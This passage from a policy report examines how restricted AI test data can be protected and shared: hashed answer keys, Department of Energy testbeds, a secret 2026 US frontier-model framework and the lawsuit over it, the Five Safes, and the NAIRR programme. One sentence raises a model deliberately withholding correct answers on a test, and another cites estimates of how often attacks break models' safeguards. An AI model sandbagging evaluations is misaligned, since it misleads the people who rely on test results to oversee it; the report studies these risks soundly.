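On average, the attacker would find the answer in about half the time. Bricman wants answers to be obscure but unambiguous, and suggests using something such as the standard name of a chemical. The third row shows that such a name is fairly weak protection against someone who has a good list and can rent computers.

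AI models weaken it further. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still include the right answer among its 100 best guesses, and one processor core can check them in 100 minutes. Bricman replies that such a model already has part of the knowledge, but concedes that confirming the right guess could be valuable to an attacker. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so attackers now need fewer guesses.

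Reporting only the total score would not solve this. An attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total moved, much as a participant can extract hidden labels from a leaderboard. Bricman also considers adding decoy questions to waste attackers' time, but decoys make the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions were truly dangerous, a model could miss all of them and still score 90%, far above a model that got only the dangerous ones right.

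Hashing also does not stop a developer from lying about its score or a model from withholding correct answers. Nobody can audit the hashed answers. If a chemist's correct answer fails to match, the chemist cannot tell whether the published key is wrong or the experts wrote the same answer differently.

Questions like DualChem's would be hard to hash in any case, because a useful answer about how to make a protein has several steps, and two correct explanations will rarely match letter for letter. Hashing suits questions about short, obscure facts, which are probably a weaker test of whether a model could guide someone through an attack. A secure enclave can handle long answers and also hide the questions, but the tester and the developer have to agree to use one.

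### Government testbeds for secret data

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, uses separate computer systems for data of different sensitivity. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes AI testbeds at seven national laboratories and says the department has systems for open science, controlled unclassified information and classified data. Outside researchers can use some testbeds through the host laboratory. Others are open only to joint projects with agencies, universities or companies. Department staff also use testbeds to probe AI models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

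Separating the systems lets a tester use the least restrictive one that protects a given dataset. On a single shared system, the rules for the most sensitive dataset would apply to all the others. The department does not explain on that page who decides which system a test belongs on or who checks results from the classified systems.

Stormbreaker, a newer testbed, relies less on fixed questions. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced it in July. It tests language models and AI agents in power systems and industrial control environments. Testers can change one component at a time, such as the model's instructions or tools, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. If a scenario leaks, they can presumably build a variation.

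A flexible testbed could also help an attacker find the most effective combination of model, instructions and tools. The department expects operators to use Stormbreaker to study AI in both offensive and defensive roles. It invites utilities, equipment suppliers and "other organizations" to email it, but its announcement gives no criteria for vetting them.

#### The TEST AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have NIST and the Department of Energy jointly run a pilot programme of testbeds. Five senators from both parties introduced the bill on 7 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill lapses if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

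The version they introduced sets these deadlines:

- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and Energy departments must sign an agreement that gives NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities.
- Within 90 days of that agreement, the Commerce Department must set up a working group of at most ten people from government, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran may not join.
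- Within a year of its creation, the group must write a strategy for measuring AI systems, including how readily they leak data. The Commerce Department must publish it.
- Within two years of the bill becoming law, NIST must develop testbeds that follow the strategy.

If everyone used all the time allowed, NIST would have about three months between receiving the strategy and the deadline for the testbeds.

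The bill defines a testbed as a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", and requires people from government, companies and universities to review the results. It covers only AI systems that federal agencies use. It has no rules on who may see restricted test data, when to retire a dataset or whether to publish scores. NIST would have to work out how a test on secret data can be transparent or replicable.

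### The undisclosed framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

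The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The order required only the benchmarking process to be classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had nevertheless decided to show the framework only to participating companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

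Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define "state of the art". A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that had not seen the terms might decline to volunteer.

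In June, government officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing internally.

#### The freedom of information suit

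Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September in a federal court in Washington (Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The defendants were the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's main complaint was that the executive branch was choosing, without outside oversight, which companies could release products and which customers got them.

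The government soon produced 132 pages but blacked out nearly all of them (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four subjects: the framework's text, its trusted partners, its legal basis, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes GOLD EAGLE as a government-industry clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with AI.

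On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied for all the defendants that it was withholding every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details from the government's index:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, privileged communications |
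| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, but it shows that the government was approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework.

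The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. An agency that agrees to process a set of records can normally still claim that the law exempts them from release, so the government did not necessarily break the agreement.

### Which parts need to be secret

#### Test items

Critics of the framework largely accept that the test itself may need protection. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

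#### Methods and thresholds

A tester can usually describe its methods without revealing its questions. The testing company Gray Swan does this for dangerous subjects, including chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps the test items private but publishes the method and results for each of its 17 benchmarks. In November 2026, for example, it estimated that a single attack had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan gains publicity from these reports, and its tests are not classified, so a government hacking test may need to reveal less.

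Hiding the threshold might stop a developer from tuning a model to score just below it, though such tuning is already difficult if the developer cannot see the questions. Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models score. If they do, secrecy mostly disadvantages companies outside the programme.

#### Results

Criminals could use a published score to find the model that is best at hacking. The government could reduce this risk by delaying publication until the developer has added safeguards, or by publishing only a broad rating. If it publishes nothing, a hospital or power company that buys the model has to rely on the developer's own account. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that this defeats the purpose of a second opinion.

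Congress could see results that the public cannot. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

#### Rules and participants

Officials have defended keeping the framework private by citing national security and saying the document is still changing. Ongoing changes are a weak reason, since an agency can publish a dated version and revise it later. National security may justify withholding some passages. The framework is supposed to cover cybersecurity and insider risks, and details of how the government guards an unreleased model could help someone steal it. The names of trusted partners are sensitive for a similar reason, and the government adds that they come from developers' confidential customer lists.

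None of this obviously applies to the definition of a covered model, the steps for submitting one or the criteria for choosing partners. Companies need this information to decide whether to take part, and outsiders need it to judge whether the government treats competitors equally. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption as well as avoidable mistakes. The released records do not show that officials favoured any company, but so much is blacked out that they would be unlikely to show favouritism even if it had occurred.

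The government says it cannot separate any releasable passage from the rest of the 60 pages. But a White House spokesperson earlier defended the secrecy by arguing that unclassified material need not go to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That argument suggests at least some of the material was unclassified. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the government to release any part that the law does not exempt. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

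## The US National AI Research Resource: letting researchers in

Protect Democracy had to sue for the rules of the government's framework for testing new models, and it received almost nothing. By contrast, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), is meant to give outsiders access to resources they could not otherwise get. It provides American researchers and students with computing power, datasets, AI models and software. It could one day give them access to restricted test data too, but the bills and plans behind it barely address this.

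### From pilot to permanent programme

The NAIRR Task Force (2023), a federal advisory group, drew up the plan. It proposed several levels of access to data, with the data providers in control, and a single website where researchers could request both data and computing. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

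One of the pilot's four parts, NAIRR Secure, was for research that needs privacy and security protections. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were to jointly lead it. OpenMined joined the pilot as a partner to help researchers study data that owners cannot share directly. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that there is 10,000 to a million times as much non-open data as open data. OpenMined makes software for studying non-open data, so it has an interest in the figure being large, but even a much smaller gap would leave most data unavailable to researchers.

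The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). By September it had supported more than 800 research projects, and NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with help from its counterpart in Texas. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) had offered up to $35 million over five years for this work. The centre runs the website, supports users and coordinates the organisations that supply data and computers. It may not spend the money on its own research or on the computers that researchers use.

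NSF's announcement of the centre does not mention NAIRR Secure, so it is unclear whether the secure strand will continue under that name or at all.

### The CREATE AI Act

NAIRR has no law of its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Don Beyer, would give it one. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte told colleagues he worries advanced AI research may soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

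The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, after replacing its entire text. The committee summarised the replacement, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), as "conforming and technical changes", but the amendment removes most of what the bill offered on testing AI.

| | Original bill, March 2025 | Replacement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
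| Start | Within a year of becoming law | Only if NSF judges the pilot successful, with no deadline |
| Testing AI systems | One of four stated purposes | Not a stated purpose |
| Datasets | Criteria for inclusion, curated collections and an open data commons | Listed as a resource |
| Testbeds | Access arranged with NIST, and a catalogue of open testbeds | Listed as a resource |
| Privacy | Review of applications, and audits of both data and research | Review of the resources, and training for users |
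| Security | Minimum requirements for everyone, with stricter tiers allowed | Compliance with existing research security laws |

The original also reserved a "significant percentage" of computing for projects focused on subjects such as privacy, safety and trustworthiness. A study of why models fail a safety test would probably have qualified. The replacement drops this requirement too. NAIRR's operator could still adopt any of these rules, since both versions let it write policies, but Congress would not require it to.

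Eligibility changed less. Both versions admit US-based researchers, teachers and students at universities and non-profits, federal staff who need access for their work, and small businesses that have received federal funding. The original excluded anyone employed by, or acting for, China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The replacement bars any institution that operates in a "foreign country of concern". Read literally, the new rule could exclude everyone at an American university with a campus in China.

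The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), although Obernolte thought Congress could combine it with others for a vote in December. In November he still hoped the House would pass the wider AI package before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Four senators from both parties have introduced a companion bill. Both bills lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends. NSF can continue NAIRR without them, as it has since 2024, but a later administration could then end it more easily.

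### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies faced the problem of admitting researchers to confidential data long before AI testers did. A national statistics office holds tax, health and census records that economists want to study, and it used to have two main choices: keep the records inside or publish a version with most of the detail removed. According to Data Foundation's *The Five Safes* (2023), Felix Ritchie developed a framework for the ground between these extremes, to describe the Virtual Microdata Laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics. (Microdata are records about individual people or firms.)

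The framework splits the decision into five questions, which Lifebit's *How to Master the Five Safes Data Governance Framework* explains along these lines:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data lawful, ethical and appropriate?
- Safe people: will these researchers use the data responsibly?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves reveal?
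- Safe outputs: could the published results expose anything confidential?

Asking five questions about a request, instead of a single yes-or-no question about whether the researcher may have the data, lets a host relax one condition by making another stricter. A student with no track record could work on detailed records in a locked room if staff check every result before it leaves. The same student could take home a less revealing version of the data. This trade has limits, since an unlawful project is unacceptable even in a locked room.

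British health research has moved in this direction. HDR UK's *Trusted Research* describes a 2020 strategy to stop sending researchers copies of health data and instead have them work remotely inside a secure system, under the Five Safes.

The framework gives a host five questions to ask but no standard for judging the answers. DARE UK's *Privacy Risk Assessment Framework* found that organisations interpret the questions differently, and that others can judge how well an organisation uses them only if it explains how it dealt with each one. It proposes that organisations write down their criteria and use them to sort requests into tiers of risk. If an AI testbed published its criteria, a rejected researcher could also check whether the host had applied them fairly.

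### A worked example

Suppose a university researcher wants to know why models fail on a sequestered test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Two leading models both score 70%. The host could offer her four levels of access, and might set the five conditions like this:

| | Scores only | Marks for each question | Supervised viewing | A copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anyone | Researchers at known institutions | Named researchers with no ties to a model developer | The same, with their university also liable |
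| Project | Any | A short description | An approved research question | An approved plan with an end date |
| Setting | Public website | Her own computer | The host's room or a locked-down remote screen | Her university's secure system |
| Data | Totals | Right or wrong, without text | A random sample of questions | The whole test |
| Outputs | Host limits how often it scores a model | She may not publish individual marks | Host checks her notes and drafts | She checks her own, and the host may audit |

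#### Scores only

The researcher can see from the scores that each model missed 300 questions, but not how many of those questions the models missed in common. She also learns almost nothing about why they failed. Very little of the dataset leaks, provided the host limits repeated scoring.

#### Marks for each question

A researcher with a table of right and wrong answers can count the questions that two models both missed. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss about 90 questions (30% of 300). If they both missed 240, she would suspect a common weakness or a batch of faulty questions. A question that the best models miss and weak ones get right may have a wrong answer in the key, so she could send the host a list of these questions to check.

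Even without the question text, the marks could reveal answers to a developer. A developer that had logged the questions and its model's answers during testing would learn 700 correct answers and could rule out one of the four options for each of the other 300. The host can shuffle the question numbers before releasing the table, but labels such as the topic may still let a developer match some rows. In a medical test, such labels could also help identify patients.

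#### Supervised viewing

Reading the questions lets her look for causes of failure, such as an ambiguous sentence, a blurred image, a wrong answer key or a step that the model consistently gets wrong. She doesn't need to see every question, because a random 100 of one model's 300 failures would let her estimate the share due to any one cause to within about eight percentage points, with 95% confidence. Outside inspection like this might have exposed FrontierMath's errors much sooner.

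She could leak what she remembers. If she passed on 20 of those questions and the model's developer trained on them, the score could rise by two points, enough to change the ranking of models with close scores. Leaking even one question about weapons or one patient's record could do harm.

Checking a researcher's outputs is harder here than at a statistics office. An economist usually wants to publish averages, which reveal little about any one person, but the most convincing evidence that a test question is bad is the question itself. The host could let the researcher quote a few examples and retire them from the test. Retiring thirty would remove 3% of the questions.

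#### A copy

With her own copy, she could test her explanations by rewording questions, changing the numbers and running the new versions on open-weight models. But the whole test could leak, and the host would have only a contract to rely on.

The host can support most of these experiments without handing over a copy of the data by running a researcher's code on its own computers, as hospitals do for developers with MedPerf. For most studies, the marks followed by a supervised look at a sample would probably be enough.

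### What access costs researchers

NIH's controlled-access data, which include genetic and clinical records, illustrate what the copy level requires in practice. Stony Brook University's *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data* tells researchers that they need approval, must meet each repository's terms and may need a special computing environment. NIH tightened its security requirements on 25 January 2025. The University of Pittsburgh responded by setting up a cloud system for its researchers, which it describes in *New changes to the NIH genomic data sharing policy*.

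The University of California, Riverside, forbids researchers to put such data on a laptop, an office computer, an external drive or an ordinary campus server, according to UCR Research Computing's *Secure Enclave Data Ingress & Decryption Protocol* (2026). The data may go only into the university's "secure research enclave", which is an isolated computer system that the university manages, not the kind of chip-based enclave that keeps its operator out.

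These rules show what a university has to provide, but not how long researchers wait for approval or how often applications are rejected. NAIRR's published figures do not show this either. In its first 18 months, the pilot connected more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states, and NSF's September announcement gives a total of 800 projects. The announcement does not include rejection numbers, approval times or the number of projects that used sensitive data, so it does not show whether NAIRR's secure access works well or how much it is used.

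### Does slow approval favour rich universities?

Small colleges may lack the secure systems that wealthy universities can pay for, and the staff who know how to fill in the forms, so their researchers may not apply. Long waits also do more harm to researchers on short contracts and to students. A student who waits a year for data may have to choose another subject, and OpenMined reports that graduate students make up most of the NAIRR pilot's active users.

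NSF calls access to AI infrastructure "highly uneven" across the country. The main proposed remedy is for universities to share secure systems instead of each building one. In June 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center opened part of its campus cluster to NIH's controlled-access data, according to Bruch (2026). That part meets the standard companies normally need to meet to handle controlled unclassified information. The centre now leads NAIRR's operations, so it has relevant experience, but the cluster serves its own campus and does not by itself help a college elsewhere.

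Congress has tried to help smaller institutions directly. One law (available on GovInfo) requires NSF to set up a pilot that pays for secure computing enclaves and helps regional universities comply with rules on sensitive information. NSF's newer regional AI hubs programme has $100 million for up to ten hubs, or about $10 million each if ten hubs share it equally. That money is for coordination, staff and training, while local partners contribute towards the computers, so regions with rich partners may gain the most. Both versions of the CREATE AI Act also require a free tier of access to NAIRR.

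These measures reduce the cost of computing but not the wait for permission. A testbed host can do more about both. If it provides the viewing room or remote screen, the researcher's college does not need a secure system. It could also promise a decision within a fixed time, and publish its refusals by type of institution to show whether the objection is right.

### What NAIRR leaves open about model testing

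Much AI research uses datasets to train models, but training on a sequestered test dataset ruins it as a test. The two versions of the CREATE AI Act and NSF's description of the centre's work list datasets and testbeds as separate resources, and have no rules for data that are restricted because they form a test. They do not require users to keep such data out of training, or a repository to separate its test data from the rest.

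Under the original bill, NAIRR would have offered an API to AI models, and the pilot's partners include OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who tested one of their models on restricted questions through such an API could reveal the questions to the model's developer. Neither version of the bill prohibits this.

It is also unclear who could refuse a request. The Task Force wanted data providers to control access, which makes sense for a hospital protecting its patients. But a developer that owns a test, as OpenAI owns most of FrontierMath, could use that control to turn away critics. Eligibility could also be too broad. A start-up that builds AI models can qualify as a small business with federal funding, and neither version of the bill bars it from seeing tests its own models compete on.

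Approval from NAIRR might not give researchers access to NIST's tests either. The 2026 text directs NIST to support NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate" but does not mention the AI Technology Evaluation. NSF has left the operations centre to work out security requirements and, in consultation with NSF, the criteria for accepting datasets. The centre's first detailed plan, due three months after the award, could include separate terms for test data.
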